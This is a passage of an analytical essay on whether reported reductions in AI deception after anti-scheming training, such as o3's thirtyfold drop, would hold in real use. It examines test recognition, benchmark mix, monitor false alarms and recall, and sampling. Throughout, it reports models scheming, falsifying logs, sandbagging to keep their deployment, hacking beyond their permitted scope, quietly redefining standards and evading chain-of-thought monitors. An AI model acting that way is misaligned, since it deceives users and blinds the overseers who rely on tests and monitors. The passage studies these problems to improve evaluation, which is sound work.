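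The same change could not bring the rate down to the 0.4% that o3 reached after anti-scheming training, because with these numbers the measured rate never falls below 2%, the rate when the model recognises the test. Even if the model never deceived in the runs it recognised, it would have to recognise at least 97.5% of runs for the measured rate to reach 0.4%, since 16% × (1 − *a*) could be at most 0.4%.

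Because the deception rate in recognised runs cannot be below zero, the formula implies that the rate in unrecognised runs is at most the measured rate divided by (1 − *a*). The next table applies this limit to o3's final rate of 0.4%. The last column assumes that o3 deceived in at least 13% of unrecognised runs before the training, which is true if recognising a test did not make it deceive more.

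| Share of runs recognised after training | Highest possible rate when unaware | Smallest real reduction when unaware |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 26-fold |
| 50% | 0.8% | 16-fold |
| 90% | 4% | 3.3-fold |
| 97.5% | 16% | none |

If models recognised a test only when they mentioned it, most of the thirtyfold reduction would have to be real. GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in at most 26.8% of runs, and even a rate of 50% would leave at least a 16-fold improvement in the unrecognised runs. But if the true share were close to the 98.9% or more that GPT-5.2's detector classified correctly, the limit would be 36% or higher, which rules out very little. (GPT-5.2 is a later model than o3, so neither figure can stand in for o3's own rate.)

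The formula can also test OpenAI's suggestion that awareness helps explain why deception fell less on Chat Deception, its set of realistic conversations, than in the staged tests. Suppose the 2.2-fold reduction on Chat Deception was the real improvement and recognition produced the rest of the fall in the staged tests. The rate in unrecognised runs would then have dropped from at least 13% to at least 5.9%. For the measured rate to fall to 0.4%, o3 would have had to recognise at least 93% of the staged runs and deceive in almost none of them. That is possible if most recognition was unspoken, but differences between the tasks could produce the same gap without any recognition.

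Anthropic's blackmail experiment gives some idea of how strong the effect can be. If the blackmail rate stayed at 55.1% when the model didn't recognise the test and 6.5% when it did, going from no recognition to complete recognition would cut blackmail by a factor of 8.5, which is large but well short of thirtyfold. The experiment tested a different model and a different kind of misbehaviour, so it doesn't limit how large the effect could be for o3.

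Test recognition could explain a large measured reduction even if it is no more common after training than before, as long as it is common throughout. Suppose a model recognises 98% of runs as tests both before and after training, and its deception rate in the other 2% stays at 16%. If training lowers its rate in the recognised runs from 12.9% to 0.08%, the overall measured rate falls from 13% to 0.4%, as it did for o3. In this example, the model has learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests.

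*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways a measured reduction could be limited to the tests. A model might have learned habits that happen to depend on features of the tests, or it might detect the test and deliberately follow a different policy. The paper treats the two as impossible to tell apart by observing behaviour within the test. The second is more worrying for someone deciding how far to rely on the model, but either would prevent the reduction from carrying over to production traffic.

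### When awareness and misbehaviour move together

Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed metagaming through o3's training and found that recognising a test often doesn't make a model behave better, though the arithmetic so far has assumed that it does. Misbehaviour fell most clearly in Log Falsification, the staged scenario in which honest measurements could get an organisation shut down. Late in capability training, the model metagamed in 54.9% of runs and took misaligned actions in 95.2%. By the time OpenAI deployed o3, the rates had fallen to 2.7% and 0.7%.

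The model's explicit mentions of being tested can't explain that improvement, because they became much rarer as the behaviour improved. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to leave metagaming out of its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think both are possible and were still working on a way to tell them apart.

The second explanation is demanding if it assumes no improvement in unrecognised runs. For the rate to fall from 95.2% to 0.7%, o3 would have had to recognise more than 99% of runs while mentioning oversight in fewer than 3%. It would also have had to start behaving differently when it recognised a test. If both early figures describe the same runs, at least half of all runs contained both metagaming and misaligned action. The earlier checkpoint would then have falsified the log in at least 91% of the runs in which it metagamed, close to its overall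 rate of 95.2%.

Other scenarios followed different patterns. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% at the late checkpoint to 58.3% in the deployed o3. In a scenario where a high score on a set of questions would block the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions, mainly deliberate underperformance, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A rise in awareness detected by a monitor in this scenario would have been poor evidence of whether the test overstated the model's honesty.

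One reason is that a model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the test rewards. It might correctly conclude that researchers are checking its alignment, then wrongly decide that they want it to follow every instruction, including a harmful one. Incentives also affect how much the model reasons about the evaluation. In the scenario with the blocked deployment, such reasoning increased during capability training when a high score would block deployment. There was no comparable increase when Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule so that a low score would block it.

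*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, 2025) reports that deception fell when prompts were rewritten to look more like real use, contrary to the usual worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. The workflow scores each prompt's realism with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, and rewrites prompts to raise the score. The largest reduction in deception, about 29%, was in Claude 4.1 Opus, while refusals increased. Xiong concludes that reasoning models are more prone to deceptive answers when they perceive a test. If that held for a particular evaluation, an increase in test awareness would hide some of the progress that training had made. The rewriting may also have changed how tempting or clear the prompts were, so recognition may not explain the whole difference.

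Later models have also misbehaved while recognising that they were in a test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Meta's Muse Spark voiced awareness of being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. Muse Spark named Apollo in its reasoning and described scenarios as "classic alignment honeypots", yet still took covert actions and underperformed on purpose to preserve its deployment. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) describes an agent that concluded it was in an artificial capability test and therefore tried more inventive hacks outside its permitted scope. GPT-5.2's poor scores in December 2025 are also hard to reconcile with a simple rule that recognition improves behaviour, because its detector classed nearly every traditional test as recognisable.

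### Tests that are harder to recognise

If recognition distorts the results, small changes to make the tests more realistic will do little to help. Ivanov and dan_moken (2025) found in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily detected tests for scheming. Longer prompts and less obvious conflicts between goals made the scenarios look only modestly more realistic to the model. They concluded that making a scenario convincing would require changing its deeper style and structure.

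Developers can also remove the spoken signs of recognition without removing the recognition itself. In forum comments, Ivanov writes that the measures Petri, an automated auditing tool, uses against evaluation awareness work well against spoken awareness. But models that examine the transcripts afterwards can still tell that they came from a test, he says. A developer who watched only the chain of thought would conclude that *a* had fallen close to zero when it might hardly have changed.

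Ivanov's post "LURE: Alignment Evaluations to Reduce Evaluation Awareness" describes a set of scheming tests that he says he made indistinguishable from production data. This is the standard that matters for prompted awareness, and the traditional tests in OpenAI's study fell far short of it. But the result rests on his own brief account, and even if one classifier can't tell two sets of transcripts apart, another model, or a later one, might.

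Ivanov also reports that models behaved the same way when he made a highly realistic alignment benchmark less realistic. He notes that a similar experiment by others did change behaviour, so the effect apparently depends on the test. Such experiments are useful because they vary the clues that a scenario is a test while keeping the temptation the same. Running one on o3 before and after anti-scheming training would help show how much of the thirtyfold reduction came from the model recognising tests. If the reduction were equally large in an obvious version of a scenario and in one the model could not recognise, awareness would be a poor explanation for it. If it were smaller in the realistic version, the difference would indicate how much the usual tests had overstated it.

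Writing more realistic test scenarios cannot remove every clue that they are tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the risks researchers test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet perform in real use. A model with this information could reasonably infer that it is being tested, however authentic the files and emails look, if it had the opportunity to blackmail an executive an hour before he replaces the company's AI system.

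Anthropic ran into this limit with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a system card passage that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his website, the company declined to report full results from its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often mentioned being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the scenarios when it didn't say so, because they were all close variants of the same three plots. In a 2026 article on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model had not mentioned an evaluation, but acknowledged that this was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of awareness. This filter therefore leaves *a* unknown in the remaining runs.

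## How do test scenarios differ from what users actually ask?

Even if models never recognised a test, a reduction measured in simulated environments might not carry over. Researchers usually design scenarios that give the model a goal and make honesty a disadvantage, whereas someone asking ChatGPT to tidy a spreadsheet seldom does this. Williams and colleagues write that evaluations often draw their prompts from "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". The distortion affects both which situations the model is given and how strong the incentive to deceive is in each.

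### The mix of situations

The deception rate in production is an average over everything that users ask, weighted by how often they ask it:

production rate = sum over situations of (share of traffic × deception rate in that situation)

The rate in a set of tests follows the same formula, except that the researchers choose the shares. Training lowers the deception rates but doesn't change the shares, though what users ask may drift between releases. It may lower the rate far more in one situation than in another.

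Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model deceives users in two situations. In 4.5% of traffic, it gets a task it cannot finish and often claims to have finished anyway. In another 1%, it has something to gain from a calculated lie, as when the model at the logistics firm falsified its safety log to meet a deadline. Suppose training then halves the simple overclaiming and cuts the strategic deception thirtyfold.

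| Situation | Share of traffic | Deception rate, before and after | Contribution to total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task it cannot finish (overclaiming) | 4.5% | 40% → 20% | 1.8% → 0.9% |
| Something to gain from a lie (strategic) | 1% | 20% → 0.67% | 0.2% → 0.007% |
| Everything else | 94.5% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| All traffic | 100% | | 2% → 0.907% |

Total deception falls only 2.2-fold because overclaiming made up 90% of it before the training. The total would have fallen by about the same factor even if the training had eliminated strategic deception. A test made up entirely of strategic situations would show the full thirtyfold reduction in strategic deception.

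The overall reduction also equals 1 ÷ (0.9/2 + 0.1/30), where each kind's share of the old total is divided by the reduction for that kind. The same formula shows how much a test's result depends on its mix of deception. If overclaiming made up 1% of the deception in the staged tests and strategic lies made up the rest, the measured reduction would be 26-fold, compared with 12.5-fold if overclaiming made up 10%.

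The example's 2.2-fold reduction matches the reduction on Chat Deception after anti-scheming training, but this doesn't prove that the mix of situations explains that result, because other assumptions fit equally well. If strategic deception had made up 30% of the total, cutting overclaiming about 1.6-fold would have produced the same reduction.

The premise has some support, since OpenAI says the Chat Deception conversations do not capture the complex scenarios of its scheming tests. OpenAI could check the explanation by sorting the deceptive answers by type and reporting how much less often each type occurred.

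### Supplied goals and pressure

The wording of a scenario can change the deception rate even when the situation stays the same. In Log Falsification, a few added words raised the share of runs in which GPT-5 gave the auditor a false report from 3.4% to 21%. Apollo Research first wrote "Your goal is X", then made X the only goal and added that nothing else mattered. In 18% of the runs with the stronger wording, the model also stood by its false report during the audit.

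Estimating a production rate from these results would require knowing what share of the organisations that use GPT-5 in this way write each kind of instruction. The rate would be about 12% if half used the stronger wording and about 3.6% if one in a hundred did. Apollo's experiment was not designed to measure those shares.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of goals and pressure separately in 400 invented workplace scenarios, using older models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs with neither a goal nor pressure. Pressure alone, such as a threat to replace the model if it failed, added 2 to 8 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as ensuring the model's continued deployment, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models with reported figures. Few ChatGPT users have a reason to give the model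 a goal like that.

Even the lowest of these rates comes from selected scenarios. Before the main experiment, Ruan and colleagues ran four models through candidate scenarios that included a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it. They kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed. This is a sensible way to find scenarios that distinguish between models, but it excludes those in which no model schemed.

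The automated monitor may have inflated the rates further. Measured against human labels, its accuracy and precision were both 83.03% and its recall was 100%. This combination is possible only if the monitor flagged every run in the sample, including the 17% that human labelers did not flag.

Giving the model a goal also makes the results harder to interpret. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that instruction-following and role-play can produce behaviour that looks like strategic deception, and that researchers too rarely check how much their results depend on design choices. The GPT-5 transcripts partly support this. With the stronger wording, the model typically reasoned that the goal in its instructions overrode its default policy of honesty. The auditor still received a false number, so the harm would be real whatever the cause. But a developer could fix this by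 teaching the model that honesty outranks an operator's goals, and the model might still bluff about broken code when nobody had given it a goal.

### One test against another

A generally honest model should have a low deception rate across very different scenarios. Several benchmarks now make it possible to check this, and their results often disagree.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks set in 28 professional fields, including clinical medicine and financial compliance. Both versions of a task share the same facts, files and tools. The neutral version has only routine requirements, while the induced version adds one of four conditions: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive unnoticed, or a conflict between objectives. The researchers count an agent as deceptive when it makes false or misleading statements, or takes misleading actions, to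 misrepresent the situation in pursuit of its objectives. For example, an agent deceives if it claims to have downloaded a file after receiving an error message that the file does not exist.

The inducements raised deception in all nine models and in all three types of task: tool use, coding, and long jobs in which the facts change. They also changed how the models compared with one another. The next table shows the results for two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol, with fold reductions calculated from the published rates.

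| Tasks | Neutral, Terra to Sol | Fold reduction | Induced, Terra to Sol | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.5% to 2.2% | 2.0 | 45.5% to 36.8% | 1.2 |
| Coding | 11.1% to 1.6% | 6.9 | 27.3% to 31.7% | none (a rise) |
| Long jobs | 5.5% to 1.5% | 3.7 | 84.7% to 47.8% | 1.8 |

On the neutral coding tasks, Sol deceived about a seventh as often as Terra, but with inducements it deceived slightly more often. Which model deceives more therefore depends on the test conditions. Terra and Sol are sister models, so these differences don't measure the effect of any particular training.

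Other models showed larger reversals. On long jobs, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest neutral rate of the nine models (3.1%) and the highest induced rate (99.6%). Results also varied by type of task. With inducements, DeepSeek V4-Pro deceived in 81% of tool-use tasks and 22% of coding tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 36% and 68%, respectively.

The neutral versions are also unrepresentative of ordinary work. The researchers built tool failures into selected tasks, and the long jobs include new facts that force an agent to reassess its earlier records. Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58% of the neutral long jobs, but this is not an estimate of how often it deceives users with everyday tasks.

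*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers software development and separates active from passive deception, which a single deception score would combine. In the active tasks, a user asks for something impossible without asking for a lie. The model counts as deceptive if it recognises the problem in its reasoning but presents the goal as achievable in its answer. If it never notices the problem, the result is recorded as a capability failure. In the passive tasks, the user openly asks for help in misleading someone else, for instance with a report that a failed software release succeeded. Any substantial help counts as deception, even if the model adds a warning.

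GPT-5.5 was deceptive in 3 of 120 answers on the active tasks (2.5%) and 53 of 120 on the passive ones (44.17%). The active rate rose to 55% when the user threatened consequences for failure or insisted that the task be completed.

One of the active tasks is to prove that a company's approval system has no defects, with three working days and 50 test records. Without pressure, GPT-5.5 explained that the tests could not prove this. Under pressure, it redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the scope of the tests, and concluded that the system qualified. It did not make clear that it had changed the standard.

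The passive score measures something that OpenAI's definition of deception would mostly leave out. A user who requests a false report knows that it is false, so the model has not misrepresented its own work to that user. Training a model not to bluff its users could therefore lower the active rate and leave the passive one unchanged, and a production monitor that looked only for bluffing would not notice the false reports. (The active score has a weakness of its own, because Liu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning in a separate field, and this may not match the reasoning that led to the answer.)

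The condition that produces the most deception also differs between benchmarks. Across the seven models that Liu and colleagues tested, active deception rose from 49.9% in the neutral condition to 55.6% with rewards and 68.5% with pressure. In DecepEval's tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest deception rate in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the lowest in seven. A developer who used one benchmark to decide which condition to train against could therefore pick the wrong condition for the other.

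Longer tests can give very different results from short ones. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model complete 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup while another played its supervisor. Random events, such as the loss of all the survey results that a task depended on, made the work harder. An auditing model then read the whole history and counted fabrication, concealment and evasion. GPT-4o deceived in 63.7% of interactions, compared with 29.3% on DeceptionBench, an earlier test with single exchanges. For o4-mini the rate was 31.3%, compared with a 5.0% failure rate on another short test, SnitchBench.

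Neither comparison isolates the effect of length. SnitchBench tests a different behaviour, whether models report wrongdoing to the authorities. Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of DeceptionBench's scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to judge whether an answer was deceptive. In a better-controlled check, Xu, Zhang and colleagues had the auditor judge the same work by looking only at the step after each event. The auditor found 7.1% more deceptive cases when it read the whole history, so its longer view explains little of the gap, and the tasks and the pressure probably explain more.

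The model o3 did worse than o4-mini both in the long simulation and in OpenAI's staged tests before anti-scheming training. In the simulation, o3's rate was 41.4%, and both models' rates were more than three times as high as in OpenAI's tests.

A result from one simulated environment therefore may not predict the result from another, even for the same model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still lack validity because it covers too little of what it is meant to measure. Repeating a test makes its measured rate more precise but doesn't broaden what it covers. A moderate reduction in deception across several different kinds of test would be better evidence about production than a very large one in a single family of scenarios.

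### The purpose of a stress test

Researchers who build these scenarios can fairly reply that they never meant their rates to estimate how often deception happens in real use. A stress test is meant to find out what a model can be led to do, so extreme instructions and strong temptations belong in it even if users rarely write such things. Williams and colleagues also separate stress-testing from estimating how often something happens, and recommend replayed conversations only for the latter.

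This is a good answer to the objection that o3's 13% rate of covert actions is unrealistically high. It is a weaker defence of the thirtyfold reduction as a measure of general progress, because the size of the reduction, like the rate itself, depends on the mix of situations tested. The reduction shows only that o3 became much less likely to take covert actions in those scenarios.

An extreme scenario also doesn't necessarily reveal the worst a model will do. In the same tool-use tasks, Xu, Yu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 deceived in 58.7% of cases when they gave it only an incentive, but in only 19.3% when they added pressure, conflict and opportunity. Its refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. Many of its transcripts contained safety warnings, which suggests that the combination made the manipulation obvious. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the long simulation, where its deception rose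 with pressure but dropped at the most critical level, as it began reminding itself to be honest. A developer who tested only the most dramatic version of a scenario could miss deception that a milder, more common version would produce.

Reducing deception in rare situations can still be valuable, because those situations may become more common. In the invented example, suppose that strategic situations grew from 1% to 10% of traffic, replacing requests in which the model never deceived anyone. Total deception would be 3.8% without the training and about 0.97% with it, a 3.9-fold reduction compared with 2.2-fold at 1% of traffic.

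## Can rare deception be counted reliably in production logs?

To check whether a reduction carried over, a developer has to count deception in real use before and after the training. This is fairly easy for common kinds of deception. OpenAI's monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's answers, so 10,000 conversations would yield about 480 flags. But the serious deception studied in staged tests may occur once in 10,000 conversations or less. At that rate, a sample can contain too few cases to compare, and false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. The count also misses any deception that the model hides well enough to avoid being flagged.

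### How many conversations a count needs

Suppose a developer checks N randomly chosen conversations, with a perfect monitor, and finds no deception. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

Finding zero cases in 700,000 conversations, roughly the size of the GPT-5.4 production sample that Williams and colleagues used, would mean a rate below about 0.43 in 100,000. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. A service that gives 100 million answers a month could still produce 430 deceptive ones each month, consistent with that result.

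The bound also assumes the conversations are independent. If most of the deception came from a few companies whose instructions encourage it, a sample could easily miss those companies, and the true rate could be well above 3/N.

Zeros also make it difficult to calculate a fold reduction. If 20 cases fall to none in samples of equal size, the ratio is infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate for K cases in N conversations as (K + ½) / (N + 1). Here it would give an estimated 41-fold reduction, but the 95% lower limit on the reduction is only about sixfold.

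One of their results shows how a score of zero can mislead, though it concerns extremist content rather than deception. All four GPT-5-series models scored zero on the challenging prompts for extremism. But the rate of extremist content in production rose from 0.8 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4, a more than fivefold increase that the test missed.

Finding a new kind of deception takes more data than ruling out a known one, because a single odd answer may not attract an auditor's attention. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice any new misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, or about 0.5% for each kind. Each kind must then appear about 20 times on average, because a count with that average falls below 10 only 0.5% of the time. In 700,000 conversations,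 that is a rate of about 2.9 in 100,000, almost seven times the 3/N bound.

Comparing two models is even harder. Suppose a developer expects λ cases before the training and the training halves the rate, so the expected number in the same number of conversations afterwards is λ/2. Counts of rare, independent events approximately follow a Poisson distribution, and the square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about ½ unless the count is very small. The difference between the two square roots therefore has a standard deviation of √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71.

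To have an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power) in a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the expected difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

√λ − √(λ/2) = 2.80 × 0.71

The left side equals 0.293√λ, so √λ is about 6.8 and λ is about 46. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs roughly 460,000 conversations from each period. If it occurs once in a million, the developer needs roughly 46 million from each.

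Larger reductions take less data to detect. A thirtyfold reduction requires about nine expected cases, or 90,000 conversations at a rate of one in 10,000. This figure comes from an exact calculation, because the square-root approximation is less accurate when the second count is close to zero. A 1.25-fold reduction requires about 350 cases, or 3.5 million conversations. A developer could therefore confirm fairly quickly that a thirtyfold reduction had carried over in full, but would need much longer to establish that only a small part of it had.

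For example, the rate at which the model falsely claimed to be working in the background in ChatGPT traffic fell from 16 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 to 8.3 for GPT-5.4. In a sample of 200,000 answers from each model, these rates would correspond to about 32 and 17 cases. The 95% interval for the reduction would run from about 1.1-fold to 3.5-fold, so the developer could be fairly confident that the rate had fallen but would have little idea by how much.

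Production traffic also changes from week to week. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the models' standing instructions during these periods, and some is probably chance. The GPT-5.2 sample contained about 200,000 conversations over a little more than seven weeks, so a behaviour with a rate of 16 in 100,000 would appear only about four times a week. Chance alone could easily produce two cases one week and seven the next. An A/B test removes most of the problem of changing traffic, but it still needs enough cases.

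### What false alarms do to a small rate

So far the monitor has been perfect. A real one misses some deception and flags some honest answers. Its false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that it flags. The overall flagged rate combines this with recall, the share of deceptive answers that it catches:

flagged rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

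true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

OpenAI published the recall (84%) and precision (81%) of the monitor it used on o3 and GPT-5, but not the false-positive rate. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, will be higher when the same monitor is used on a model that deceives more often.

The formula requires an assumption about which traffic the 81% precision applies to. If it held on o3's traffic, the 4.8% of answers that the monitor flagged would consist of 3.89 percentage points of correct flags and 0.91 of false alarms. Dividing 3.89% by the recall of 84% would give a true deception rate of 4.6%. The false alarms would come from the 95.4% of answers that were not deceptive, so the false-positive rate would be 0.91 / 95.4, or about 0.96%.

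If recall and the false-positive rate were the same for GPT-5, its true rate would be (2.1 − 0.96) / (84 − 0.96), or about 1.4%. The true rate would then have fallen 3.4-fold from o3 to GPT-5, compared with 2.3-fold for the flag rate. False alarms would make up a larger share of GPT-5's flags than of o3's, so the flag rates would understate the improvement.

The next table repeats the calculation for other false-positive rates, with recall fixed at 84%.

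| False-positive rate | True rate, o3 | True rate, GPT-5 | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 2.3 |
| 0.41% (81% precision on GPT-5 traffic) | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.6 |
| 0.96% (81% precision on o3 traffic) | 4.6% | 1.4% | 3.4 |
| 1.5% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 5.5 |

OpenAI measured the precision on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations and did not say what share were deceptive. If half were, the published figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The rate on real traffic cannot have been above 2.1% for GPT-5, because the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's answers in total. But the table shows how much the reduction can change even with rates below that. I would treat the 3.4-fold figure only as a reasonable correction under one assumption.

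When deception is rarer, nearly all of the monitor's flags are false alarms. Suppose the same monitor, with a false-positive rate of 0.96%, is run on a million answers, of which 100 (one in 10,000) are deceptive. It correctly flags 84 of them and wrongly flags about 9,600 honest answers, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 12,000.

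If training then halved the deception, the total would drop by about 40 flags out of 9,640, but a count of that size varies by about 100 in either direction by chance. Detecting the change with 80% power would take about 87 million conversations in each period, roughly 190 times as many as with a perfect monitor. The false-positive rate would also have to stay almost constant, because a rise of 0.004 percentage points would offset the drop in flags. A new model that phrases its reasoning a little differently could easily cause a shift that small.

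### Deception that the monitor cannot see

The correction formula also requires an accurate value for recall, but a developer can estimate recall only from deception that someone has already identified. The estimate leaves out any deception that shows in neither the answer nor the chain of thought.

A change in the monitor's recall between models can look like a change in honesty. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.96% but recall was 84% for o3 and only 60% for GPT-5, GPT-5's true deception rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.4%, and the reduction from o3 would be 2.4-fold instead of 3.4-fold. The available evidence suggests that recall was higher for GPT-5, not lower. In a section added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-5's reasoning was on average more informative to monitors than o3's. But the comparison covered 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, so it doesn't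 establish the monitor's recall on real conversations.

In the same tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and final answers, and they generally did better when the reasoning was longer. OpenAI wrote that the results of the anti-scheming study also rely on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

The conversation and the answer may be enough to count some everyday failures, without the model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues tried to forecast ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. But the rates they were trying to forecast came from graders that did read the reasoning, so both the forecasts and those rates would miss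 deception that leaves no sign in the reasoning.

Newer models have made the problem more serious. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

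OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its alignment evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Still, the decline extends beyond tests that ask for evasion. In OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's reasoning also contains less incriminating information, according to a system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The Stack quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

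The model's design may contribute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which a monitor cannot read as text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that The Information's original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the extent of this design.

The trend seems to have continued. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Users would care about this form of deception, and a developer would be trying to count it with a monitor that may now detect less of it.

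Before comparing flag counts for two models, a developer can at least check whether the models' reasoning is equally readable. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) propose scoring legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They found high scores for several leading models in 2025, but warned that changes in training or architecture could take this readability away. The scores describe how a model reasons by default and can't show whether it would hide something deliberately.

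If a monitor has recall r, zero flags in N conversations gives an upper bound of about 3 / (rN) on the rate of deception. For the GPT-5 monitor this is 3.6/N, slightly higher than the 3/N for a monitor with perfect recall. If the monitor caught only one in ten cases of some well-concealed kind of deception, the bound for that kind would be 30/N, and if it caught none, there would be no bound however large N was.

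### Conversations missing from the sample

The monitor does not see every conversation, because the ChatGPT sample excludes business accounts and several other kinds of traffic. Williams and colleagues left out some of this traffic to respect users' privacy choices and some, such as conversations with file attachments, because their processing pipeline could not handle it. Their graders also labelled only the last answer in each conversation, so they did not count misleading statements made earlier.

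These gaps matter because people use the models in different ways. A company that connects a model to its accounts gives it different work from a student who asks for help with an essay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sample represents 60% of all traffic and that deception occurs there once in 10,000 answers. If the rate in the other 40% were one in 1,000, the overall rate would be 4.6 in 10,000. Collecting more conversations from the first group would make the estimate for that group more precise but would not reveal the rate in the other 40%.

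### Human review and severity grades

The most direct way to remove false alarms is to have people check the flagged answers. In the example with a million answers, reviewers would read about 9,640 flagged answers and, if they judged them correctly, keep the 84 that were deceptive. A stricter second monitor could sort the flagged answers first and save reviewers much of that work.

Missed cases are much harder to find this way. The remaining 16 deceptive answers would be scattered among about 990,000 that the monitor passed. If reviewers read 10,000 of these at random, they would most likely find none, and the 3/N bound would still allow for almost 300 missed cases, several times the number that the monitor caught. Reviewers can therefore estimate the monitor's precision with a reasonable amount of work, but its recall on rare deception remains largely unknown.

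Human reviewers make mistakes too. OpenAI had people check a different grader, which looked for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, and they agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had. Deception may be harder to judge than factual accuracy because reviewers also have to decide what information the model had.

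A single deception rate also counts minor and serious cases together. OpenAI notes that its precision and recall figures for GPT-5 mix fairly minor deception with more concerning kinds. Grading cases by severity lets a developer see whether the serious ones fell, but leaves fewer cases in each group. If GPT-5's true rate was 1.4% and one deceptive answer in 100 was serious, serious deception would occur 1.4 times in 10,000 answers. Detecting a halving of that rate would take about 330,000 conversations per period, even with a perfect monitor.

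In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. The strength of that evidence depends on the underlying counts. If Astra received 10 flags and Sol 20, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. If the counts were 100 and 200, chance would be a very poor explanation, and the main question would be whether the monitor detected Astra's misbehaviour as reliably as Sol's.

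### Oversampling risky conversations

A developer can also look for deception where it is most likely and correct for having done so. Suppose the overall rate is one in 10,000, and 80% of the cases occur in the 1% of conversations where a tool has failed. The rate is then 0.8% in that group and about one in 50,000 in the rest. The developer samples 50,000 conversations from each, finds about 400 cases in the first group and one in the second, and weights each rate by its share of traffic:

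0.01 × (400 / 50,000) + 0.99 × (1 / 50,000) ≈ 1 / 10,000

An unweighted average would have given a rate of about 0.4%, about 40 times too high. Treating a failure rate on challenging prompts as a production rate makes the same mistake. The developer can correct for it here by weighting each group by its known share of traffic. Developers generally don't know that share for prompts chosen because earlier models failed on them.

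The gain in precision is smaller than 400 cases would normally give. The standard error is about 20% of the estimate, compared with 32% for a simple random sample of 100,000 conversations, so the method is about as precise as a simple random sample 2.4 times as large. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the supposedly safe group, which makes up 99% of traffic but contributed only one case. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of their method but did not use it for the published rates.

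### Making a rare answer more common

Instead of choosing different conversations, researchers can make the model itself more likely to misbehave. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with activation steering towards harmful answers. They then use importance sampling, a standard statistical method, to work out how often the ordinary model would have written the same answers. Each harmful answer receives a weight:

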